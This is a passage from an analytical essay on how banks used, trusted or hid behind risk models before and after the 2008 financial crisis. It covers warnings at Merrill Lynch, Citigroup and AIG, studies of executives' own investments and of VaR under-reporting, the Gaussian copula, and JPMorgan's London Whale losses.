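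Jeffrey Kronthal, who oversaw Merrill Lynch's mortgage trading, had informally limited its CDO holdings to $3 billion or $4 billion, the *New York Times* reported in November 2008. Merrill dismissed him in July 2006 and went on to accumulate $30.4 billion of super-senior tranches. John Breit, a Merrill risk manager, lost much of his access to the mortgage desk. According to *All the Devils Are Here* (2010), by Bethany McLean and Joe Nocera, he made his own rough estimate in 2007, found losses in the billions, and took it to Stanley O'Neal, the chief executive. Both accounts come from journalists writing after the collapse, when people had reason to want a reputation for caution. But Kronthal set his limit before the collapse, and it meant giving up business.

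The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness* also reports that in September 2006 an analyst on Merrill's own research staff wrote that demand for subprime assets could dry up quickly and cause a sudden drop in earnings. Merrill did nothing about the warning, and that same month it announced that it would buy First Franklin, a subprime lender. At the end of the year, Dow Kim, who ran the investment bank, told his staff to reduce credit risk, but too many deals were already under way.

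Richard Bowen's warnings at Citigroup concerned loan quality, not risk models. He was responsible for checking the quality of more than $90 billion of home loans a year that Citigroup bought from other lenders. *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (2010) describes how, for about $50 billion of these loans a year, all to borrowers with good credit, the original lender did the checking and Citigroup reviewed only a sample afterwards. Reviewers were supposed to approve at least 95 percent of the sample, and the approval rates in the monthly reports generally met that target.

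In mid-2006 Bowen found that the reported 95 percent approval rate combined two groups of files. Reviewers had fully approved only 40 percent. They had approved another 55 percent on condition that missing documents, such as proof of income, turned up and confirmed the lender's figures. The reassuring total came from simple addition, but it hid as much from the managers who read it as any VaR figure.

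Bowen began warning in June 2006. Citigroup kept buying, and the share of defective files rose to over 80 percent in 2007. On 3 November 2007, the day before Prince left, Bowen e-mailed Robert Rubin and three other senior people to ask for an investigation by company officers from outside his division. By 6 February 2008 other managers had taken over the last of his underwriting duties, and Citigroup put him on leave the following week.

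These loans were mostly not the ones behind Citigroup's super-senior tranches. Citigroup sold about 80 percent of them, largely to the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the danger was that it would have to buy back the bad ones. Its 2009 accounts show a charge of $493 million for loans it might have to buy back from those companies, which was small beside its CDO losses. A missing document also does not mean that a borrower has defaulted. Bowen's findings bear on the models indirectly, because a model that estimates defaults from a borrower's stated income will be unreliable if nobody has verified that income.

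### AIG Financial Products

AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary of the insurer AIG, sold credit default swaps on super-senior tranches. Gary Gorton, a finance professor who worked for it as a consultant, built the model that decided which tranches were safe enough. Forster (2010), in *Testimony of Andrew Forster Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, explains how it worked:

1. The model took the credit ratings of all the bonds in a CDO, lowered some of them, and assumed that owners would recover less than usual after a default.
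2. It applied default rates meant to be worse than those of the worst recession since the Second World War.
3. It calculated how much the lower tranches had to absorb before the super-senior tranche could lose anything, and the company added a further cushion.

AIG sold protection only above that level. The parent company's credit risk committee then reviewed nearly every deal, using a list of the bonds and their ratings. Cassano (2010), who ran the subsidiary, presents this as a rigorous process in *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*. But the model and the committee's list both used the agencies' ratings, so the committee's review was not very independent of the model.

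The model estimated only defaults, but many of the contracts also required AIG to post collateral if the market value of a tranche fell. For example, AIG might insure a $1 billion tranche and owe collateral for any fall beyond the first 5 percent. If the price dropped to 80 cents on the dollar, AIG would have to post $150 million at once, even if the tranche never missed a payment. The same fall on $62 billion of tranches would require $9.3 billion.

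Salmon's *How AIG Failed* quotes a 2008 *Wall Street Journal* report that AIG knew the model left out collateral calls and write-downs. Who knew about the collateral terms is less clear. Cassano told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he knew about them, but Gene Park, an executive at the subsidiary, said that he and most of his colleagues did not.

In 2005, Park had doubts about the mortgages. Gorton had told him that subprime and similar loans made up only a small part of the CDOs. Park asked a colleague to check, and the colleague found that the share was much higher and told him, "I can't believe it". Park thought of a friend who had lost his job and still got a loan for a new house, and concluded that this was "horrendous business".

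In July 2005, Andrew Forster, who ran a trading desk in London and reported directly to Cassano, wrote to Gorton and the main salesman that AIG was taking on "a huge amount of sub prime mortgage exposure". He asked whether the model needed extra analysis for interest-only loans, borrowers with low credit scores and pools concentrated in a few regions. He also wanted closer scrutiny of the managers who could change a CDO's contents after AIG had insured it.

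Cassano agreed to an inquiry. The team spent months talking to banks and analysts, one of whom was so optimistic about housing that Gorton thought he was "out of his mind". Park did not claim to know that prices would fall. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, "I'm not going to opine on whether there's a train on its way", but said he was not getting paid enough to stand on the tracks. In February 2006 the subsidiary announced that it would stop insuring CDOs with subprime mortgages. An investment banker told Park that others would take AIG's place.

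The decision did not end the business. Cassano told investors in December 2007 that deals already in the pipeline had continued through the first quarter of 2006. Insurance Journal's *AIG Filing Casts Doubt on ‘Limited Exposure’ Claim* (2010) found that 25 of the 178 insured securities in AIG's later filing, with a face value of about $19 billion, dated from after 2005. A little more than half of the underlying CDOs came to market after the first quarter of 2006. Some of these deals may have been consistent with the decision, which covered only subprime. Two were backed by commercial mortgages, and seven were pieces of CDOs with "Prime" in their name. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the company was still completing deals in July 2006, and that it insured a CDO with heavy subprime exposure during the wind-down.

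Forster and Cassano both say the company considered hedging its existing swaps but decided against it because they thought the older mortgages were sound. Although the executives had overruled the model on new deals, they deferred to it on the existing ones. Forster writes that hedging would have run "counter to the credit risk analysis" on which the business was based.

McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, point out that managers of some of the older insured CDOs could add new mortgages, including the especially bad loans of 2006 and 2007, to replace those that had been repaid or had defaulted. Forster had asked about those managers in July 2005.

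By contrast, another part of AIG sped up its purchases of mortgage securities and similar assets after 2005. It funded them by lending out bonds belonging to AIG's life insurers and taking cash as security. By the end of 2007, 65 percent of that cash was in investments sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults, although the bonds' borrowers could ask for their money back at short notice. By McDonald and Paulson's count, this business lost at least $21 billion and the swaps lost more than $30 billion.

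Banks began demanding collateral on AIG's swaps in July 2007. AIG's subsidiary chose a model for estimating the tranches' market value only in September, so it began disputing prices without a method of its own. That October, Goldman Sachs asked for $3 billion more and got $1.5 billion. In 2002, Jorion had called contracts that require a company to pay cash when its credit rating falls "highly unadvisable", because they take cash from the company when it is weakest. He thought they posed no danger to the wider system. AIG's swaps included such terms, and government support for AIG eventually reached $182.3 billion.

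Cassano still said in 2010 that few of the swaps would have suffered real losses if AIG had kept them. McDonald and Paulson followed the securities until October 2014 and rejected the claim that they were "money good". The Lowy Institute, summarizing their work, puts the losses on the insured securities at $10 billion or more. Gorton's model was therefore wrong about defaults as well, though collateral calls hurt AIG sooner.

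AIG's history is also evidence against one of Rajan's proposals. He had suggested making managers leave perhaps a tenth of their pay in the assets they managed until a year after they quit. Highly paid staff at AIG Financial Products already had to defer up to 45 percent of their pay and could lose the deferred amount if the business did badly.

### What became of each warning

| Who warned | Subject | Response |
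|---|---|---|
| Taleb | Model: VaR | Ignored |
| Daníelsson and colleagues | Model: banks using similar ones | Ignored |
| Rajan | Pay and hidden tail risk | Ignored, after public criticism |
| Li | Model: trust in his own | Ignored |
| Kronthal | Size of CDO holdings | Removed |
| Breit | Value of CDO holdings | Sidelined, then heard too late |
| Bowen | Loan quality | Ignored, then sidelined |
| Park and Forster | Loan quality and concentration | Acted on late, and only for new deals |
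| Goldman's finance chief | Ten losing days in a row | Acted on |

Most of the warnings in the first four rows were addressed to regulators, economists or the financial press, and none included advice to a specific bank to sell a specific asset, so "ignored" is a little unfair to the executives.

The two warnings that changed a firm's positions came at AIG and Goldman. In both cases, someone with direct access to the decision asked the firm to do less of something it was already doing, and nobody had to agree on a forecast first. It also helped that the boss was receptive. According to Park, Cassano had already berated a salesman over the volume of swaps. At the investment firm PIMCO, the people worried about loan quality were running the business, and the firm stopped managing new CDOs.

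Specific warnings could still fail, though. Kronthal's limit was as specific as anything Park proposed, but it conflicted with Merrill's ambition to be first in CDOs. Bowen had counted the files, but the division he reported to regularly sent its staff memos celebrating its growing market share.

### Could executives have known whom to believe?

All these people are remembered because a crisis followed. Nobody seems to have counted the warnings from the same years that were not borne out, so the share that proved right is unknown, but it was probably low. According to Nocera, Taleb likes to say that he has made money as a trader only three times, in the 1987 crash, the dot-com bust and 2008. He made a great deal each time, but a bank president who followed his advice would have had to explain poor results for most of those two decades.

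For a long time, the data also went against those who said that modern finance was making markets more volatile. Jorion counted the months in which American shares lost more than 5 percent and found fourteen in the 1970s, nine in the 1980s and five in the 1990s. Rajan replied that a long calm does not prove that tail risk is absent. He was right, but he also admitted that nobody would know whether his worries were serious until something tested the system.

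Ben Bernanke, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 2006, called a large national fall in house prices "a pretty unlikely possibility" in an interview quoted by the Cato Institute. *In Modeling Risk, the Human Factor Was Left Out* reports a study by Fed economists, who found that Wall Street analysts' models had correctly predicted serious trouble for subprime securities if house prices fell by 10 or 20 percent, but that the analysts had given such a fall very low odds. Executives could therefore have gotten a useful estimate of their losses if prices fell 20 percent, but not of how likely that was.

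Executives could not have judged Rajan's forecast, but they could have checked several of the internal warnings within days. Park's colleague looked up the subprime share. Anyone at Citigroup could have repeated Bowen's count of the files, and adding up Merrill's unsold tranches required no theory. Such checks would have shown that the firm's own reports were wrong or incomplete, though not when house prices would fall. Errors or gaps in those reports are a good reason to reduce a position until somebody corrects them.

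The case for closing Citigroup's CDO desk depended on how large a loss executives could imagine. The business brought in at most half a billion dollars of revenue in its best year. Giving that up makes sense if the chance of losing $17.4 billion, the subprime write-off for the last quarter of 2007, is more than about 3 percent a year. If the worst imaginable loss is 10 percent of the $43 billion in tranches, the chance has to be more than about 12 percent. Citigroup's harshest stress test implied a loss of around $215 million, and even the certainty of losing that much would not have justified closing the desk.

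## Did executives trust the models or use them as cover?

Executives who kept their mortgage positions despite the warnings may have believed the ratings and risk reports they received, or they may have wanted the business anyway and used the numbers to justify it. Their later testimony can't settle this, because claiming ignorance or honest error, as Prince did, protects the person who claims it. Their actions at the time are better evidence, especially what they did with their own money.

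| Evidence | If people trusted the model | If they used it as cover |
|---|---|---|
| Private investments | They leave their own money exposed to the same risk | They keep their money out or withdraw it early |
| Reported numbers | Errors have nothing to do with what the bank gains from them | Errors favor the bank, most of all when it is short of capital |
| Reaction to bad news | They cut the position or repair the model | They explain the failure away and carry on |
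| An unwelcome output | They accept it as readily as a welcome one | They change the assumptions, the model or the person in charge of it |

None of these tests is conclusive. An executive who doubted the models may have been unable to sell his shares, and one who trusted them may have sold some to spread his risk.

### The homes of securitization managers

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested whether people in the mortgage securities business expected a housing crash. They used public records to trace the home purchases and sales of 400 of the 1,760 people registered for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most of the 400 were vice presidents or managing directors. The researchers deliberately included many people from firms at the center of the crisis, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and AIG.

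The study compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. The analysts are the more useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom.

A manager who foresaw the crash could have sold a home in time. Timing a sale is hard and moving is expensive, but he could at least have avoided buying more property. In 2005, near the top of the market, the three groups behaved like this:

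| Transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Bought an extra home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

After adjustments for age and for already owning several homes, the managers made about 7 more such purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts did. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, though it could explain the smaller gap with the lawyers. The managers were especially eager buyers in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much more than in New York. By the end of 2010, trading homes instead of keeping the ones they owned in 2000 had cost the managers more than it had cost the analysts.

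The managers' average income when they bought a home rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006, so bonuses might explain the purchases. But people who knew the boom was temporary should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income, whereas the managers' average ratio of price to income rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4. The managers also don't seem to have shifted the risk to their lenders, since the typical mortgage stayed near 80 percent of the purchase price.

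This is strong evidence that the industry as a whole did not know a crash was coming, but weaker evidence that managers trusted the models. These managers were not subprime borrowers, and one of them could have expected poor families to default while feeling confident about a condominium in Los Angeles. The records also can't show whether a few of them bet against housing in another way, such as by short selling homebuilders' shares. Still, a manager who expected house prices to keep rising had little reason to doubt an AAA rating that depended on the same expectation.

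### Chief executives and their shares

The best direct evidence about top executives comes from *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010), a study of 98 American banks and investment banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in his bank worth more than eight times his total pay for that year.

If these executives had seen the crisis coming, they should have sold their shares. More than three-quarters reported no sales in 2007 or 2008. Total sales were about 2 percent of the executives' holdings in a typical quarter, and new grants of stock roughly replaced what they sold. A search of the required filings found no chief executive who used a contract to protect himself against a fall in his bank's shares. The median loss on shares was $5.1 million. The average was $31.5 million because a few executives had enormous holdings.

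Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found that banks did worse when their chief executives had more to lose from a fall in the share price. A stake one standard deviation larger went with a stock return about 10 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the executives had known their positions were dangerous, because those with more of their own money at stake should have taken less risk. Larger cash bonuses were not associated with worse results.

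These findings make it unlikely that many bank chiefs secretly expected a collapse, but they don't show what the executives thought of any model. The median bank in the sample had assets of $15.5 billion, so many of the executives ran ordinary lenders and probably never had to evaluate a super-senior tranche. Insider-trading law also discourages chief executives from selling shares on bad news that isn't public.

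### The money already taken out

The chief executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman each lost more than $900 million on paper between the peak of their firms' share prices in early 2007 and the collapse in 2008. Commentators took such losses as proof that bad incentives could not have caused the risk-taking. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that this ignored what the executives had already taken out. They added up the bonuses and share sales of the top five people at each firm from 2000 to 2008, in 2009 dollars:

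| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327m | $164m |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | $1,106m | $850m |
| Total taken out | about $1.4bn | about $1bn |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800m | about $600m |

Both teams made hundreds of millions of dollars overall, while shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. Neither firm took back any of the bonuses it had paid for the boom's record profits.

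The timing of share sales at Bear Stearns and Lehman doesn't suggest that the executives expected their firms to collapse. The Bear Stearns team received about $318 million from share sales in 2003 and only $48 million in 2007. Lehman's team received about $170 million in 2005 and $116 million in 2007. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not anticipate the collapse, since the executives still held so many shares when it happened.

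They argue instead that the pay gave executives a reason to run an excessive risk of disaster. Suppose a strategy earns an executive an extra $20 million a year in cash but carries a 5 percent chance each year of wiping out $100 million of his shares. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so the strategy is attractive to him even if he estimates the danger correctly. At the start of each year, he can honestly expect to avoid the disaster. When it comes, his losses will look like those of someone who thought the strategy was safe.

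So large losses are evidence that executives didn't know what was coming, but not that they weren't gambling. The losses also don't show whether an executive believed the risk report or never read it.

### Lower reported risk when capital was short

A bank's reported value-at-risk (VaR) allows a more direct test of whether executives used models as cover, because the bank gains from a low figure and the next few months show whether it was too low. The $1 billion portfolio with a ten-day VaR of $74 million needs $222 million of capital at the basic multiplier of three. If the bank chooses assumptions that cut the VaR by a fifth, the requirement falls by $44 million to $178 million.

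If returns are normally distributed, losses would then exceed the reported one-day VaR on about eight days a year instead of two or three. Eight exceptions raise the Basel multiplier to 3.75, which brings the requirement back to $222 million when applied to the understated figure. Apart from the supervisor's scrutiny, the penalty only cancels the saving, and by then the bank may find it easier to raise capital.

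Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for under-reporting in 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. A bank that is short of capital may also hold riskier positions, but an honestly reported 99% VaR should rise with the risk. Losses should therefore still exceed it on 1 percent of days, or 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days.

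When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, after a bank's shares had done badly, and when the financial system was under stress. After volatile markets, banks with little capital also raised their reported VaR less than other banks did, which suggests they used their freedom to choose the volatility estimate.

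One innocent explanation is that a bank badly prepared for the crisis might have lost capital and had a failing model at the same time. Begley and colleagues address this by comparing banks on either side of the line between the Basel Committee's green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would put it in the yellow zone, while a bank that already has five has less to lose from another. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. Model quality is unlikely to change so abruptly between four exceptions and five, though the comparison probably rests on few cases, since exceptions were rare outside the crisis.

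The same data make cover a poor explanation for executives' reliance on the models in the boom years. From 2002 to 2006 the banks' losses exceeded their reported VaR on an average of only 0.09 days a quarter, about a seventh of the expected number, so the reported VaR was usually too high. The tranches that later caused them heavy losses hardly counted in VaR. The banks seem to have shaded their numbers in response to pressure, once the trouble had started.

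A bank could lower its reported risk without inventing data byrather choosing a favourable way to calculate it. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the price history a bank used. Banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods. Each choice might be easy to defend on its own, so an outsider would struggle to prove bad faith.

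Credit risk models gave banks a similar opportunity. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that when Germany let banks use internal models to set capital for their loans, the banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain did so more. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models had predicted. Yet the banks charged higher interest on loans made under the new system, even though their models rated those loans as safer, so someone at these banks apparently knew the real risk well enough to charge for it. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that banks used models as cover, because the same banks set interest rates using a higher estimate of risk than the one they reported.

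### Quants who disliked the copula and kept it

MacKenzie and Spears conducted 114 interviews about the Gaussian copula, 29 of them with quants. They had not planned to ask whether people believed in it, but the subject came up in five of the eight interviews they held with quants before the credit crisis. These five are especially valuable because nobody was yet looking for someone to blame.

A junior quant at a hedge fund came closest to defending the copula, liking its convenience but admitting that it underestimated extreme events. The other four were critical, including three who had helped develop the model. One quant called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation". Another, who favored a rival model, responded to a question about what was wrong with the copula by offering to start listing its faults and see "if we run out of tape".

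Quants had a good technical reason to doubt the model. A pool of debts should have a single correlation that reproduces the market price of every tranche, but they always needed a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the middle ones, so they fitted the model to each price separately. Until about 2005 they could say that nothing better existed. Alternatives then appeared, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that had switched, and it was a fairly small participant in the market.

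The main reason was the way banks booked profits. Most credit derivatives ran for five to ten years, and traders wanted to book all the expected profit on the day of the deal. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for $100 million and the model values it at $95 million. If his bonus is 5 percent of the profit, booking the $5 million at once earns him $250,000 that year. If the bank spreads the profit over ten years, he gets $25,000 a year for as long as he stays, and almost no trader stayed ten years.

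After the energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, having booked such profits freely, auditors and regulators became stricter. A trader now had to satisfy several people, and the copula helped with each of them:

- **Auditors** wanted inputs that they could observe. They accepted the implied correlation of standard tranches as an observation, partly because the whole market used the same model to calculate it.
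- **Risk controllers** wanted to see that the deal was hedged. They worked out the correct hedge with the copula, so a trader who used a different model could look reckless and lose permission to trade.
- **The finance department** compared the desk's prices with those of other banks. Each month a service called Totem sent trading desks a set of imaginary CDOs to price and then showed them everyone's anonymous answers. Finance was pleased if the desk's prices were near the average.

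In January 2007 a quant who strongly disliked the copula told researchers that a model's most important role in an investment bank was as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss). Without it, he said, the traders would leave for competitors. JPMorgan came under strong pressure to use the copula. Its quants had created the version that became the market standard, but the bank began using it for its own valuations only a year later, because everyone else did.

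Using the copula was partly cover, since it justified a profit that traders wanted to book for other reasons. But the quants also had an honest reason to keep using it. A model that every other bank uses is a good guide to tomorrow's price, so they trusted the copula to predict what other traders would pay, even though they distrusted it as a theory of default. One quant imagined inventing a far better model and concluded that he could lose money on it for years, because the market would go on pricing and hedging with the old one.

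The banks' reaction to bad news was also mixed. On some days during the crisis, the copula could not match market prices for the safest tranches, much as it had failed for other tranches in May 2005. The banks' quants repaired the model, which had assumed that creditors would always recover 40 percent after a default, by making that figure fall in a bad economy. But the banks kept the copula because traders, accountants and risk controllers already understood it.

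These interviews have limited bearing on the large losses of 2008, since the quants mostly handled corporate debt, not mortgage CDOs. But they do show how a bank can rely on a model that its own experts dislike. An executive who saw a $5 million profit in a report could not tell that it depended on a correlation the quants would not have defended.

### Failing in company

John Maynard Keynes described the protection that comes from failing alongside one's peers long before anyone had a risk model. In a 1931 essay on the banks, he wrote that a "sound" banker is one who is ruined in the conventional way along with his colleagues, so that nobody can really blame him, rather than one who foresees danger and avoids it. In his *General Theory* (1936), he wrote that worldly wisdom teaches that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally."

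Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that professionals who expect to answer for every failure start to manage the risk to their own reputations as well as the risks they were hired to manage. He argued that they favor procedures that leave a record they can defend later. A director who approves a position within its VaR limit has such a record, even if the limit doesn't make sense.

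Neither writer tested bankers' motives in 2007, but some of the evidence fits their arguments. A desk passed the Totem check if its prices were near the average, so a bank whose prices were wrong in the same way as everyone else's would pass. Merrill Lynch removed the manager who had limited its CDO holdings, before anyone could know he was right.

Following convention did not protect chief executives well, though. Prince and O'Neal both lost their jobs within weeks of the first big write-downs, although their rivals had made the same mistake. Convention may have better protected the traders and risk officers below them, who could point to a rating, a limit and a market-standard model.

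### Believing what it pays to believe

A third possibility is that a person sincerely believes a model because his income depends on its being right. He checks worrying results more carefully than comforting ones. His colleagues do the same, and their confidence reassures him. Cheng and colleagues cite theoretical work by the economist Roland Bénabou on how such wishful thinking can spread through a group.

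If people believed the models because it suited them, they would risk their own money, as sincere believers would, while their firm's numbers leaned in its favor, as they would if people were cynical. Neither sincere trust nor cynicism alone predicts both. The studies found both patterns, but in different people. The home buyers worked in securitization, and the low VaR figures came from trading businesses, so the two findings can't show that anyone fooled himself.

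Two comparisons in the home-buying study come closer to showing what the sellers believed. Measured against keeping their original homes, managers who issued and sold mortgage securities did about 6 percentage points worse on their housing trades than managers who bought the securities for investors. People at the firms whose shares fell most also did worse, by a similar margin, than people at the firms whose shares held up best. If the sellers had known the securities were bad, they should have been more careful than the buyers when trading their own homes.

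Pay may have shaped the sellers' beliefs, but optimists may also have chosen selling jobs, and people at failing firms may have had to sell their homes at bad prices after losing their jobs. The study can't separate these causes. Still, its findings make it harder to believe that salesmen were generally laughing at their customers, even if some were.

Senior people's treatment of unwelcome results also fits the view that they believed the models because it was convenient. Those at UBS and elsewhere who dismissed harsh stress tests as unrealistic don't seem to have demanded proof that the mild ones were realistic. An executive using the models purely as cover would have done the same, but he would probably not have kept his shares in the company.

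### What this says about chief executives

Only the evidence on share ownership concerns chief executives directly. It supports the view that most of them thought their banks were safe. It doesn't show that a model persuaded them, and Prince apparently had no view of the model. Confidence in colleagues, good profits and a rising share price could have led them to behave the same way.

The evidence that models were used as cover mostly concerns staff below the executive level. A chief executive doesn't choose the price history for the VaR system or submit prices to Totem. He may press for growth or complain about the cost of capital, and his staff may then find assumptions that lower the risk figure. He can sincerely trust that figure without knowing that the people who handled it gained from its being low. In that case the bank as a whole used the model as cover, although its chief executive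 honestly deferred to it.

Finding out how often this happened would require internal records, especially of what chief executives did when someone brought them a worse estimate, and few such records are public. By the time John Breit reportedly took his estimate to O'Neal, Merrill Lynch already owned the tranches, so even O'Neal's reaction would reveal little about why he had let the firm buy them.

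## Did later controls on models work?

A bank can understate its risk even when its chief executive believes the figures. Regulators and banks added controls after both crises, first on lending to hedge funds and later on models.

### Stricter lending to hedge funds

LTCM's lenders had mostly ignored how much more the fund might owe them in a panic. In June 1999 twelve large banks and securities firms published *Improving Counterparty Risk Management Practices*, which advised lenders to estimate what a fund would owe if they had to sell its positions into a falling market. But the recommendations were voluntary, and banks still competed for hedge funds' business.

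In March 2021 Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the former hedge-fund manager Bill Hwang, collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion. As with LTCM, each bank saw mainly its own trades. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. Lenders had known since 1999 how to prevent such losses, but the law firm Paul Weiss found in a report for Credit Suisse's board that the bank had agreed to initial margin of only 7.5 percent on many swaps. On a $1 billion position, that margin covers $75 million of losses, so a 30 percent fall before the bank could sell would cost it $225 million.

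### Stress tests set by supervisors

Before 2008, banks wrote their own stress tests, and senior managers at UBS and elsewhere rejected harsh ones as unrealistic. In 2009 the Federal Reserve and other agencies chose the scenario for the nineteen largest American bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise a combined total of about $75 billion in capital. Annual tests followed, and banks now have to hold the required capital even if their managers find the scenario implausible.

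The tests cover only the positions a bank holds on a particular date. In March 2012 JPMorgan passed one based on its positions in 2011, while a group of its London traders was roughly tripling a bet on corporate debt.

### The 2011 guidance on models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They warned that a model may contain errors, and that a bank may use a sound model for something it doesn't suit, such as a new product. Standard & Poor's had misused a model in this second way when it took a correlation chosen for companies and applied it to mortgage securities.

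The guidance asked banks to do four main things:

- **Inventory:** keep a list of every model in the firm, with its purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use and the date of its last update.
- **Validation:** have people with no stake in the result examine the model's assumptions, monitor it in use and compare its output with what happened. Banks were to review each model at least once a year.
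- **Limits on use:** give risk staff the authority to restrict a model, and reject it if its faults are too serious to fix.
- **Effective challenge:** make sure that informed, objective people criticize the model and can get it changed.

Effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence, and one was missing in each of the earlier cases. The quants who disliked the Gaussian copula were competent to criticize it but lacked the influence to make traders and accountants give it up. LTCM's partners had competence and influence but weak incentives to challenge their models, because they were judging their own work.

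The regulators also saw that a model's users seldom question results that help them, so their challenges tend to be one-sided. They warned that agreement between a model and a benchmark can give a "false degree of comfort", which was a danger at any bank whose VaR and stress tests both relied on credit ratings. They wrote that too much caution in a model can lead people to discount its output, as bankers had done with their estimates of what hedge funds might owe.

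A bank that lacked the data to backtest a model was to fully inform senior management and add other controls. This instruction would have covered Citigroup's super-senior tranches. Prince would have been told that their valuation was weak, but he would still have had to act on that information.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan provided a test of these controls within nine months. Its Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits and also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives in London, where one trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), and the bank published its own inquiry the same year.

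In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days running. The sequence was then:

1. Risk managers asked Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, to raise the limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Their e-mail mentioned that a new model would soon cut the office's VaR by about 44 percent. Dimon replied, "I approve."
2. The bank's model reviewers approved the new model, and the office began using it at the end of January.
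3. The office's reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, and the breach disappeared.
4. The traders kept buying. The portfolio's net face value went from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March.

In May JPMorgan went back to the old model and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

Part of the fault was an arithmetic error. The office ran the model through a chain of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeler had meant to divide by their average. If a rate goes from 1.00 to 1.10, the correct answer is 0.10 ÷ 1.05, or 9.5 percent, but the spreadsheet gave 0.10 ÷ 2.10, or 4.8 percent. The error halved every measured change and so lowered the VaR.

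On paper, JPMorgan had most of what the 2011 guidance called for, including a separate group to review models. But that group required only limited backtesting of a model whose developer had never built a VaR model before. It also accepted a promise that the office would automate the spreadsheets later, although the guidance had specifically warned that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk".

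Another model got the risk about right. Under new capital rules adopted after 2008, JPMorgan was also calculating a "comprehensive risk measure", an estimate of losses in a very bad year for portfolios like this one. In February it projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, which a senior risk manager in the office dismissed as "garbage". The actual loss came close to that figure partly by luck, since the measure described an extreme case and was not a forecast. Still, within a few weeks the office had welcomed a model that halved its estimated risk and rejected one that projected a huge loss. It seems to have used the new VaR model more to justify its positions than because it trusted the model. However, work on that model had begun in 2011, before the breach, and its builders thought the old one overstated risk.

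Dimon's beliefs are harder to establish. He told the Subcommittee that he remembered no details of approving the higher limit. In April, relying on his subordinates, he called press reports about the trades "a complete tempest in a teapot". The increase he had approved was temporary and, at $15 million, small for a bank of that size. The e-mail also gave him reason to expect that the new model would resolve the problem, and he apparently didn't ask why it produced such a different result.

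The office breached its limits on VaR and various other risk measures more than 330 times between January and April 2012, and managers generally raised the limits, disputed the measures or let the breaches continue. The bank was never in danger, since it earned a record $21 billion that year. To that extent its capital was adequate, even though the controls on the model failed.

### Do chief risk officers help?

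The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to name a chief risk officer. The committee needed an independent chair and at least one risk expert, according to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

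Research on banks before and during the crisis gives some support to this policy. Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive paid well relative to the chief executive, or if its board's risk committee was experienced and active. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had less tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. In a later review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), Ellul argues that ordinary boards may be unable to restrain risk at banks, partly because government guarantees protect the banks' lenders.

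A less encouraging study of the same period, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), found that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives. The study covered 157 of the largest American banks, according to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a blog post by Ncontracts, which sells risk software.

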